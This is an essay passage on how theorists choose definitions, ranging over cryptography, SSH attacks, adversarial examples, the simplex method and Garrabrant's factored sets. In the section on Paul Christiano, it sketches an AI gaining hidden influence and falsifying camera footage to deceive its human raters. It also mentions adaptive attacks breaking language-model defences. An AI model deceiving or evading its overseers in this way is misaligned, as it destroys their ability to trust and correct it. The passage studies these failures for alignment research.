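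u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is always within ε of the true value, and the middle step holds because b has the highest proxy. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε, however many options there are and however powerful the optimiser is. For example, if ε = 1 and the best option is worth 10 but has a proxy of 9, the optimiser might instead choose an option worth 8.01 with a proxy of 9.01, but it can't choose one worth less than 8.

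A bound on a proxy's error must hold for every plan the optimiser can choose. Suppose a million plans have true values between 0 and 100, and the proxy is within 1 of the true value for all of them except one, which it overrates by 1,000. Someone who checks a hundred plans at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error, but an optimiser that compares the proxy scores of all the plans is certain to pick the overrated one.

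Small leaks are tolerable. By Pinsker's inequality, a mutual information of 0.0001 bits improves an attacker's chance of guessing the internal signal by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Engineers also don't need a general method for measuring mutual information, just as programmers routinely write programs that stop without a general method for telling whether an arbitrary program will.

Another commenter's objection, which is harder to answer, is that two signals can together reveal a key that neither reveals alone. Suppose the secret key is a single bit, the device's electricity use reveals a second, random bit, and the radio signal is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these quantities have zero mutual information, yet an attacker who records both signals can work out the key. The engineers' definition of a leak was correct, but they applied it to the radio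 signal alone. A true name protects against every way of exploiting the signals the engineers considered, but not against signals they forgot, such as the device's vibrations.

### Whether every concept has a true name

Other commenters doubted that useful true names exist for every concept. A crab or a ghost, for example, may have no good true name. In other cases an exact theory exists but is too far from what people need. The Standard Model covers all the important physics of protein folding, but biologists still needed AlphaFold, a machine-learning system, to predict how proteins fold. An exact definition may also capture something people don't care about, such as whether an agent can rigorously prove things about its successors (the tiling agents problem).

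Defenders answered that nearly every concept looks messy before someone finds the right definition, as heat, motion and the origin of species did. Wentworth recalls arguing as an undergraduate that biology was too messy for some of an adviser's research goals, and now thinks he was completely wrong. However, these examples are all successes, and nobody keeps a comparable list of concepts that stayed messy. Wentworth says it would be evidence that a concept has no true name if many capable people with strong incentives looked for one and failed, but he thinks the skill of finding true names is so rare that we seldom have such evidence.

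In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth advises researchers to "derive the ontology, don't assume it". An ontology here is a way of dividing a system into basic parts. For example, researchers who study a neural network by looking for groups of closely connected neurons would probably miss any concept that the network represents as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. Wentworth suggests changing one recognisable thing in the training environment and observing what changes in the trained network, so that the experiment shows where the concept is. Researchers can also start from an argument that one way of dividing the network is the natural one, as long as they can test the argument separately.

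This rule guards against restricting a definition by adding structure to it. Wentworth doesn't want researchers to put off exact definitions, because he thinks most of the value lies in finding the right one. However, Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, warned that people become attached to neat definitions and stop seeing what those definitions leave out.

### Rejecting a method after one plausible failure

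Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, applies a similar standard to methods for training AI. He wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between thinking of a training method that might work and trying to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. One such story is enough to reject the method, even if he has no idea how likely it is.

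For example, an AI might predict what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan, and choose the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. In Christiano's story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans then involve gaining influence in ways the raters cannot see, and using it to make the cameras show false scenes. These can look better than any real future, so the AI chooses such a plan. Christiano thinks this would probably happen eventually but is far from certain. He still looks for another method, because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

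Aiming for the worst case can make research easier. Describing how a method could fail takes less time than running an experiment, and researchers don't have to forecast what future AI will be like. Christiano can also work with extreme toy cases, as in unbounded analysis, because a method meant to work in every case must work in those too. He put the chance of finding a method that holds up in the worst case at 25–50%.

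Much depends on which stories count as plausible. Christiano once rejected a method because of a story about an AI that simulated the world atom by atom. He then noticed that such an AI would have to simulate its own computer in full detail, which is impossible. But a weaker version, in which the AI thinks in concepts unfamiliar to people, still seemed possible, so he still rejected the method. If no method survives, he may add an assumption about the world and rule out stories that violate it. So even worst-case analysis restricts the cases it considers, and theorists can disagree about those restrictions.

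Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm must go wrong under some conditions. He replied that theoretical computer scientists surprisingly often either solve a problem or explain why they can't, and that a clear example of a case nobody can handle would be valuable in itself. He hopes at best for convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, and for several years in which people look for a failure story without finding one.

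### How cryptographers define security

Cryptographers have written definitions with an attacker in mind since 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private. Rogaway (2004) recounts in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that until then, people trusted a scheme only because clever people had failed to break it. A modern definition specifies what the attacker may do and what counts as a successful attack. Cryptographers then prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard.

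One of Rogaway's examples is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. Let a program D receive either outputs of the generator or truly random strings, and let it answer 1 if it thinks they came from the generator. Its advantage is

Pr[D answers 1, given the generator] − Pr[D answers 1, given random strings].

A function that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros is a terrible generator, because a program that answers 1 whenever it sees 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2^(−200). A good generator gives every reasonably fast program at most a tiny advantage. The definition has to be limited to reasonably fast programs because a program with unlimited time could try all 2^100 seeds, and would have an advantage of at least 1 − 2^(−100) against any generator of this size. This definition therefore excludes attackers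 with unlimited computing power, which makes it weaker than zero mutual information.

For basic components, Rogaway prefers "simple, easily used, pessimistic definitions" to complicated ones that may be more faithful. The usual definition of a secure block cipher (a component that encrypts short blocks of data) lets the attacker choose everything the cipher encrypts. Few real attackers can do this, but a cipher that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones, and proofs that use the definition are simpler.

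Rogaway's *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012) describes definitions as "invented by man, not unearthed from the maws of scientific reality". Wentworth, by contrast, writes as if true names are there to be found. The difference matters in practice because someone who has invented a definition should expect to revise it when attackers do something new.

### What the proofs about SSH left out

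SSH is a protocol for logging in securely to remote computers. It divides a conversation into packets and encrypts each one. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found that the standard version was insecure, proposed small changes, and proved that the modified versions were secure. Their definition of security was pessimistic in Rogaway's sense, because it let the attacker choose messages for encryption and submit forged packets for decryption.

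Seven years later, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered parts of encrypted messages from OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software. Their technique would also have worked against the most natural implementation of one of the versions with a security proof.

The proof was correct, but the 2002 model contained no length field and no way to deliver a packet in pieces. In the model, the receiver gets a complete packet, decrypts it, and returns either a message or a single error symbol. A real receiver has to decrypt a number at the start of the packet to learn the packet's length, and must act on this number before it can check the authentication code, a tag that exposes tampering. An attacker can therefore send a piece of an earlier encrypted message as the start of a new packet, add random data in small amounts, and see how much the receiver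 accepts before it reports an error. That amount reveals what the receiver took to be the length, which reveals 32 bits of the earlier message.

If the receiver accepted any length, the attack would always succeed, though the attacker would have to send about 2^27 blocks of data on average. OpenSSH rejected lengths above 2^18 bytes, which reduced the probability of recovering 32 bits to about 2^(−18), or 1 in 262,144. A variant that distinguished two kinds of error recovered 14 bits with probability 2^(−14), or 1 in 16,384. A blind guess at 14 bits is right equally often, but here the attacker knows when it is right. Each attempt ended the connection, so a practical attack would need a program that kept reconnecting. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never recovered 32 in the time they had.

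The theoretical failure was more serious than these odds suggest. For the version with the security proof, Albrecht and colleagues described an attack that can tell with certainty which of two chosen messages a packet contains, which the proof was supposed to rule out. Recovering parts of a message did not require choosing messages for encryption, the attacker's main power in the 2002 model. The attacker only had to capture traffic and send altered traffic. Bellare and colleagues had given the attacker strong powers, but they had not thought of one that the attack used.

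Three other versions with proofs resisted the attack, but the old model could not explain why. Paterson and Watson (2010) therefore widened the model in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*. Their attacker can deliver packets in pieces of any size. The receiver stores the pieces, uses the decrypted length to decide when to check the tag, and reports bad lengths, bad tags and bad padding as different errors. They proved that one of the resistant versions is secure in this model, under standard assumptions about its components. The drawback, which they acknowledged, was that the model used OpenSSH's own length checks, so although the attacker was more general, the results applied specifically to OpenSSH.

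In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues showed in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* that OpenSSH's repair still allowed a related attack, in which the attacker times the receiver's response instead of counting data. They also proved that three newer kinds of SSH encryption protect the secrecy and integrity of messages, even when packets arrive in pieces.

*Terrapin Attack* (2023) then described a way to delete messages from the start of an encrypted conversation without either side noticing, which worked against two of the three. Both sides number their packets, starting before encryption begins. The attacker inserts a harmless message into the unencrypted opening, which puts the receiver's count one ahead, then removes the first encrypted message so that the two counts match again.

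In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) gave the attacker control over these counts and proved that the third kind of encryption, AES-GCM, is still secure. But their model covers only integrity, and its receiver again takes each packet in one piece. Under their definition, the type of encryption that leaked 32 bits in 2009 is secure against an attacker who knows the messages but can't choose them. That result is correct, because the 2009 attack violated secrecy, not integrity, but a reader who saw only the word "secure" could easily misunderstand it.

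For 24 years, the attacks on SSH have used abilities that the models omitted. This supports Wentworth's claim that exact definitions can withstand strong attackers, but only with respect to what the definitions describe. Cryptographers could also learn from each attack and then repair both the software and the model, but Wentworth's case for true names depends on the worry that alignment researchers may not get a second attempt.

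### Small changes to images

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning chose a definition that was easier to work with, and they have argued about it ever since. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make image classifiers mislabel pictures by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The usual definition of such an adversarial example, for a picture x with correct label y and a classifier f, is a picture x′ with

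‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars measure the size of the change, often as the largest change to any one colour value. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, researchers usually set ε to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The definition is very tractable because researchers can search for adversarial examples by following the classifier's gradients, and for some classifiers they can prove that a given picture has none.

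Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on defences concerned abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. Real attackers seldom have to start from a particular image and stay within a small distance of it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a spammer can write a new message. The paper asked researchers to specify what a realistic attacker wants and can do before choosing a definition.

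The definition can also include changes that make a picture's label wrong. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled about 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a strong standard attack, which was then a record. They estimated that people would score only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some of the permitted changes left a picture that no longer matched its label. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score only by agreeing with wrong labels.

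Defenders of the small-change definition can make Yudkowsky's argument about chess, that researchers who can't solve the simple version of a problem are unlikely to solve the realistic one. More than a decade of work has not solved even this simple version, which gives them some support. But progress on it would not automatically carry over to the realistic version, because a classifier that resists tiny changes to an image's pixels may still fail when someone rotates the image.

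Much of the research has since moved to language models, where attackers can write whatever they like and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a harmless request and a harmful one. Javier Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that this has made the field's problems less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Later that year, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism has therefore largely prevailed, but researchers have not agreed on a definition to replace the old one.

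### When the worst case misleads

A theorist who insists on worst-case guarantees may also reject something that works. The standard example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 for linear programming, the problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The constraints define a shape with flat sides, and the best solution lies at one of its corners. The method moves from one corner to a neighbouring one, increasing the sum each time, until no neighbour is better.

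Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 how slow this can be. In a small version of their example, the task is to maximise 4x + 2y + z, where x, y and z cannot be negative and

x ≤ 5, 4x + y ≤ 25, 8x + 4y + z ≤ 125.

The shape has eight corners. The method starts at (0, 0, 0), and the best corner, (0, 0, 125), is right next to it. But Dantzig's rule is to increase whichever variable raises the total fastest per unit, so the method increases x first. It then passes through every other corner before it reaches the best one, with totals of 0, 20, 30, 50, 75, 95, 105 and 125. With n variables, the method visits all 2^n corners, which is about 10^15 for 50 variables.

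Judged by its worst case, the simplex method is therefore a bad algorithm. Yet companies have used it for decades on problems with thousands of variables, and it usually finishes quickly. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why in 2001 with what they called smoothed analysis. If T(x) is the running time on input x, the worst case is the maximum of T(x) over all inputs of a given size. Spielman and Teng instead studied

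max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where g is random noise and σ sets its size relative to the input. An adversary still picks the input, but then small random errors alter every number in it. They proved that for a version of the simplex method this quantity grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. The slow inputs are so isolated that a small random change almost always turns one into a fast input. As σ shrinks to zero the bound grows without limit, as it has to, because without noise the adversary is back in full control.

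Smoothed analysis also excludes problems in which nearly all the coefficients are exactly zero, because adding noise makes every one of them non-zero. Most practical problems are of this kind, since each constraint involves only a few of the variables. In 2025 Eleon Bach and colleagues proposed an analysis that instead models how working simplex software behaves, including its tolerance for small errors.

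Whether worst-case guarantees are worth the added difficulty depends on how the inputs arise. An airline can ignore the Klee–Minty inputs because nobody designs its timetable to slow down the software that optimises it. But an AI that ranks a million plans by a flawed proxy will pick the one plan that the proxy scores too highly, even if the proxy scores similar plans correctly. Random noise might help if it altered the plan after the AI had chosen it and all the similar plans were harmless. It would not have helped the Soviet planners, because a slightly different lump of steel would still have been useless as a nail.

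## The case that a more general definition can be easier to work with

A more general problem is sometimes easier to solve than a narrower one. The mathematician George Pólya called this the inventor's paradox in *How to Solve It* (1945): "The more ambitious plan may have more chances of success." Theorists who narrow a definition usually expect to give up generality in exchange for tractability, but sometimes they don't need to.

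In one of Pólya's examples, the task is to find a plane that contains a given straight line and cuts a regular octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces, into two equal volumes. Calculating with the eight faces is laborious. The problem is easier to solve for every solid with a centre of symmetry, because the general version leaves out the faces, which are irrelevant. In such a solid, each point has a partner directly across the centre and equally far from it. Any plane through the centre halves the solid, because each point on one side has its partner on the other. The answer is therefore the plane through the line and the centre.

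Pólya added that the ambitious plan must rest on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present", which here means noticing the symmetry. The problem becomes hard again if we generalise further, to all solids. A suitable plane still exists, but finding it takes a calculation that depends on the solid's shape.

### The picture frame

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied a longer case in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue in which a teacher and pupils argue about Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame made of four bars joined at their ends gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

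Some of the pupils reply that the frame is not a real polyhedron, and rewrite the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It saves the formula, but nobody learns anything from it, and the next counterexample requires another rewrite. A more careful reply is to restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The restricted claim is true, but it leaves out many solids that obey the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), and it doesn't explain what convexity has to do with the formula.

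Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that the frame breaks. In Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof, we first remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. We then draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. It also stays the same as we remove triangles one at a time from the outside, in a suitable order, until one remains, for which V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the face we removed at the start gives 2. The frame fails at the first step, because even after losing a face it will not lie flat without tearing. Cauchy had tacitly assumed that every polyhedron would. The L-shaped block does lie flat, so the proof covers it.

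Once we know which step fails, we can work out what happens without it. Saw through the frame at one corner, and it becomes a bent bar with two four-sided ends. The bar has no hole, and it obeys the formula: 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. Gluing the ends together again merges four pairs of corners and four pairs of edges, which cancel out, but it also removes the two end faces, so the total falls by 2. Every further hole lowers it by 2 again. With g holes, the formula becomes

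V − E + F = 2 − 2g.

V − E + F depends on how many holes a solid has. Convex solids have none, so while the definition was restricted to them, the number never changed and looked like a constant. The restriction also ruled out the cutting and gluing that explains the formula, because those steps can produce solids that aren't convex, such as a bent bar.

The general formula has its own restriction, which is that the faces must have no holes. A cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2, although the solid has no hole, because the exposed part of the top face is a ring. Drawing an edge across the ring, from its inner boundary to its outer one, adds an edge without adding a face, so the total returns to 2. We can meet the requirement for any solid by drawing more edges in this way.

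### Operations that stay inside the class

Wider definitions are often easier to use because the classes they define are closed under more operations. A class is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. For example, the class of all solids with flat faces is closed under cutting and gluing, but cutting and gluing convex solids can produce a solid that isn't convex.

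Differentiation is an operation of this kind. The step function H, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, has no derivative at 0, where it jumps. Physicists nevertheless used its "derivative", Paul Dirac's delta, which is supposed to be zero everywhere except at 0 and yet have a total area of 1. No function fits that description. In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz widened the concept of a function so that something does. Schwartz's distributions don't assign a number to each point. A distribution T assigns a number T(φ) to each test function φ, a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded interval, and it does so in a linear and continuous way. An ordinary function f becomes the distribution that assigns to φ the integral of f times φ. The derivative of T is

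T′(φ) = −T(φ′),

which agrees with the usual derivative, by integration by parts, whenever f has a continuous one. Since φ always has a derivative, so does T. For the step function,

H′(φ) = −∫₀^∞ φ′(x) dx = φ(0),

so the derivative of H is the distribution that reports the value of φ at 0, and this is Dirac's delta. Mathematicians can now differentiate first and ask afterwards whether the result is an ordinary function.

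Generalizing functions to distributions made multiplication harder. Dirac's delta times x is zero, and x times 1/x is 1. So multiplying delta by x and then by 1/x gives zero, but multiplying x by 1/x first gives delta. In 1954 Schwartz proved that no general product of distributions avoids such problems while keeping the usual rules. Distributions therefore suit linear equations much better than equations in which the unknown is multiplied by itself, such as those for fluid flow.

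Computer scientists widened a definition for a similar reason. In the mid-1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed that a computation counts as efficient if it takes polynomial time, meaning at most about n^k steps on an input of length n, for some fixed k. A stricter standard, such as n² steps, looks closer to what people mean by "efficient", but under it two efficient programs run in sequence can make an inefficient one. Suppose one program turns an input of length n into an output of length n², and a second program processes that output. Each takes quadratic time in the length of its own input, but the second takes (n²)² = n⁴ steps, which for n = 1,000 is a trillion steps instead of a million. Polynomial time doesn't have this problem, because (n^a)^b = n^(ab), which is still a polynomial.

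The wider definition also depends less on the machine. A Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) needs about n² steps to check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, but only about n steps if it has a second tape. Switching between ordinary models of this kind can change the exponent, but not whether the time is polynomial. Complexity theorists also use the polynomial standard for other models, such as algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply.

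Defining efficient algorithms as those that run in polynomial time has a drawback. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as efficient, while the simplex method, which is fast in practice but exponential in its worst case, counts as inefficient. Edmonds warned against letting any rigid criterion discourage useful algorithms that fail it.

### When mathematicians preferred the narrower class

Widening can also destroy the tools that made a subject tractable. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented functions that are continuous everywhere and have no derivative anywhere. One example is

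f(x) = cos(πx) + (1/2) cos(13πx) + (1/4) cos(169πx) + …

Each wave is half as high as the one before, so the sum converges to a continuous curve. But each wave also oscillates 13 times as fast, so its steepest slope is 6.5 times that of the one before, and the slopes don't converge. In 1893, Charles Hermite wrote to Thomas Stieltjes that he turned away "with fright and horror" from functions like this. He had a reason, since most of calculus concerns derivatives and is of little use for a function that has none.

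Hermite's preference would have excluded most continuous functions, since Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz showed in 1931 that, in a precise sense, most of them have no derivative anywhere. It would also have excluded Norbert Wiener's model of Brownian motion, the random jiggling of a particle in a fluid. In that model, a particle typically moves about √t in a short time t, so its average speed over that time is about 1/√t. That is 10 if t is 0.01 and 100 if t is 0.0001, and it keeps growing as t shrinks, so the particle has no definite speed at any instant. Economists later used the same model for share prices.

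But the wider class did need new tools. Distributions give Weierstrass's function a derivative, though not one with a value at each point. For Brownian motion, B, Kiyosi Itô had to change the rules of calculus in the 1940s. The ordinary rule gives the change in B² as 2B dB. Itô's rule adds dt, because the sum of the squares of the tiny movements doesn't vanish.

Norman Steenrod narrowed a definition in 1967 and lost much less. Topologists want a continuous function f(x, y) to be equivalent to a rule that assigns a function of y to each x and varies continuously with x. This fails for topological spaces in general. If y ranges over the rational numbers, for example, no definition of closeness between functions makes the two equivalent in every case. In *A Convenient Category of Topological Spaces*, Steenrod proposed using only compactly generated Hausdorff spaces, where any two distinct points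 have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and a set is closed if its overlap with every compact subset is closed. (Compact sets generalise closed, bounded sets.) The two ways of describing f are then equivalent, provided that topologists slightly change the definition of the product of two spaces.

Steenrod's restriction loses little generality. It keeps nearly every space that geometers use, including the rational numbers. Steenrod also showed how to convert any other Hausdorff space into a permitted one without changing its compact sets or the main quantities that algebraic topologists calculate. He chose the class by listing the operations topologists needed and looking for spaces that supported them. A narrower class can therefore be closed under more operations than a wider one, so Pólya's paradox is not a reason to prefer the widest definition.

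### Variables that determine other variables

Infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, is one example of a more general definition in alignment theory. Another concerns cause and effect. The standard tool is the causal graph, which Judea Pearl did most to develop. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow from one to another stands for direct influence. A rule called d-separation uses the arrows to determine which variables must be independent of which others, given the values of some third set of variables. Researchers who try to recover the graph from data usually assume both the Markov condition, under which all of these independences hold in the data, and faithfulness, under which no others do.

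Faithfulness fails when one variable determines another. Suppose X is the roll of a die, Y is whether the roll is even, and Z is a report of Y that is wrong 10% of the time. The natural graph is X → Y → Z. Once we know Y, also knowing X doesn't help us predict Z, as the graph implies. But once we know X, also knowing Y doesn't help either, because X determines Y. The graph doesn't imply this second independence, since an arrow joins Y directly to Z. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses an example of the same form to show that the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs, becomes unreliable when some variables determine others. The algorithm removes the link between two variables if it finds that they are independent given others. Here it would remove Z's links to both X and Y, leaving Z unconnected.

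No other graph of these variables does better. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a similar example in which Y is the average of several quantities. If a graph separates X from Z given Y, and Y from Z given X, then by the rules of d-separation it also separates Z from X and Y together, but the report depends on the roll.

Researchers could avoid the problem by leaving out either X or Y, but then they couldn't describe one system at two levels of detail, which theorists of abstraction want to do. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a photograph is a function of the pixels.

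### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, traces the difficulty to the choice of variables, which must be made before Pearl's method can infer causes from data. That choice already contains a lot of information. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason correctly from the wrong variables. Garrabrant therefore starts with only a finite set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and considers every variable that can be defined on those outcomes. Many of these variables determine one another, so causal graphs are inadequate.

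Garrabrant uses a factored set in place of a graph. A partition of a set S divides it into parts that don't overlap. A variable, for instance, partitions a set of outcomes by grouping those that give it the same value. A factored set is S together with a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element of S. For example, let S be the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V whether the two match. X and Y can serve as the factors. So can X and V, because the first bit and whether the second matches it determine the whole string.

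The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are X and V, the history of X is {X}, the history of V is {V}, and the history of a variable Y that depends on both is {X, V}. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One variable comes before another if its history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history is also larger.

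Suppose a machine prints two bits, X and then Y. X is 1 with probability 0.7, and Y copies X with probability 0.9. V records whether the bits match. An observer who sees only the finished strings finds 00 in 27% of cases, 01 in 3%, 10 in 7% and 11 in 63%. The bits match 90% of the time whatever X is, so X and V are independent. But they match 79% of the time when Y is 0 and 95% of the time when Y is 1, so Y and V are dependent.

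Garrabrant proves that X comes strictly before Y in any factored set where X and V are orthogonal and V isn't constant. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of V. X and V are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors, and all of X's history must be in Y's. By the same argument, Y's history contains all of V's. V isn't constant, so its history isn't empty, and Y's history is therefore larger than X's. The observer can conclude that the machine settled the first bit before the second.

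With only X and Y as variables, a causal graph could not show which came first, because an arrow in either direction would fit the data. A graph that included V would give the right answer here, but someone would have to think to include it. Garrabrant also suggests the method could help identify natural concepts. If a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green, then number and colour come before the contrived concept "blue and 0, or green and 1", which depends on both.

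The wider search is hard to carry out. A set of eight outcomes has 1,681 factorisations, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. The true process may also involve factors that leave no separate trace in the outcomes. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide if a list of independences implies that one variable comes before another.

### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their 2024 framework as a "reframing" of finite factored sets. It replaces partitions with coordinates, which makes the comparison with causal graphs simpler. A factored space is a product of finite sets,

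Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ,

and each coordinate is an independent source of randomness. A factored space model adds a function from Ω to the possible observations. It is a model of some observed probabilities if independent random choices of the coordinates can produce them. Every function on Ω counts as a variable, so an average has the same standing as the quantities it averages.

The history of a variable is again the smallest set of coordinates that determines it, but conditioning requires more care. Suppose two coins land independently and we learn that they match. Each coin now reveals the other, so the history of the first coin has to include both. In general, let C be the set of outcomes that remain possible. The history of X given C is the smallest set J of coordinates that determines X within C and satisfies

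C = C_J × C_rest,

which means that any combination of the J coordinates found in C can occur with any combination of the others found in C. Two variables are structurally independent given a third if, for each value of the third, their histories have nothing in common.

This definition handles the die correctly. Let the first coordinate be the roll and the second be whether the report is right or wrong. Given the roll, Y is fixed, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of the report. Given that the roll is even, the report can be right or wrong whether the roll is 2, 4 or 6. The roll then depends only on the first coordinate and the report only on the second, so they are also structurally independent. With nothing given, the roll's history is the first coordinate and the report's history is both coordinates, so they are dependent. A single model therefore represents all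 these relationships, which no graph could do.

The main theorem, which Garrabrant first proved in 2021, is that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given it under every choice of probabilities for the coordinates. This theorem covers every function of a graph's nodes as well as the nodes themselves, while the corresponding theorem about d-separation covers only the nodes. Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space in which nodes are structurally independent exactly when they are d-separated in the graph, and "is an ancestor of" becomes "comes strictly before".

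However, the converted models can be enormous. Each node needs a coordinate for every combination of values its direct causes can take, so a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 coordinates. The new definition makes the theorem more general without making the calculations easier.

Another weakness is that every set of observed probabilities has a trivial model with one coordinate. In this model, all variables that vary have the same history, so it implies nothing about which of them are independent. A researcher therefore has to look for a model whose structural independences match those in the data.

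The 2024 paper also has no counterpart to Pearl's rules for interventions, which predict what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. Such rules are harder to state when one variable is a function of others. In the two-bit example, we could change the second bit by changing the first and keeping the match, or by keeping the first and breaking the match. In 2021 Garrabrant called a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history, which leaves no such choice. The second bit is not counterfactable, and an average usually isn't either.

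### Infinite spaces and coincidences

Both versions require a finite set of outcomes, which excludes most of physics. Garrabrant expected the main theorem to hold with infinitely many outcomes and finitely many factors, but not with infinitely many factors. For example, in an endless series of coin flips, one variable could be whether all the coins land heads and another whether they all land tails. Both variables depend on every coin, so their histories should overlap. But whatever the coins' biases, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the variables are always independent.

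Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, found a version of the theorem that holds for any number of factors, finite or infinite. Mayer fixes a reference distribution, considers only distributions with the same probability-zero events, and ignores those events. In the coin example, at least one of the two variables becomes a constant with an empty history, and the contradiction disappears.

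The drawback is that a theorist has to choose the reference distribution, and the simple test for histories no longer works. Mayer constructs a variable Z on a two-dimensional space such that learning Z leaves either a single point or four points at the corners of a rectangle. In the finite theory, the two coordinates would then have to be independent given Z. Here each value of Z has probability zero, so the probabilities of the four corners depend on how Z stretches the space around them. In one version, these probabilities are in the proportions 1, 1, 1 and 15/16. The coordinates are then dependent, because independence would require multiplying the probabilities of diagonally opposite corners to give the same result for both pairs, and the results are in the proportion 1 to 15/16.

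All these versions still exclude independence that depends on exact probabilities. If two fair coins land independently, whether they match is independent of the first coin, but this stops being true if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time. Under structural independence, the fair case counts as a coincidence, and a theorist who infers histories from data must assume the data contain no such coincidences. This is the part of the faithfulness assumption that Garrabrant kept. It looks mild, because almost any small change to the probabilities destroys an independence that isn't structural.

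People sometimes arrange such coincidences deliberately. A one-time pad combines each bit of a message with a random key bit, and the result is independent of the message only because each key bit is exactly as likely to be 0 as 1. In a factored space, the encrypted text has the message in its history, so the two count as dependent, and the definition misses the independence that makes the cipher secure. Garrabrant raised a related problem for one intended use of the theory, which is to reason about the probabilities an agent assigns to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Sets of four possibilities that are at least approximately equally likely will probably come up often in that setting. There are three ways to split four such possibilities into pairs. When the possibilities are exactly equally likely, any two of these splits are independent but together determine the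 third, and no factored set can give the three splits histories consistent with both facts.

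## The case for several limited definitions

Some theorists doubt that any one definition will serve every purpose. They would rather keep several limited ones and remember what each leaves out. The best-known argument for this approach comes from ecology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) wanted to combine population genetics with population ecology. Population geneticists studied evolution but usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists let the environment vary but treated all members of a species as genetically alike, so nothing in their models could evolve.

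A complete model of both would need perhaps 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Nobody could solve the equations, and any solution would be too complicated to understand. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists give up generality because they want exact short-term predictions about one population. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism and use simple equations, much as they use frictionless systems in physics. Levins preferred to give up precision. He might assume only that one quantity rises with another, and predict only which of two environments has the larger effect.

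In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins claimed that the best available models can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another, but accepted that a poor model can improve in every respect at once. A definition can therefore become both more general and easier to use, as Euler's formula did, without contradicting his claim.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober had disputed even that. They compared two equations for the growth of a population N:

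dN/dt = rN and dN/dt = rN + αN².

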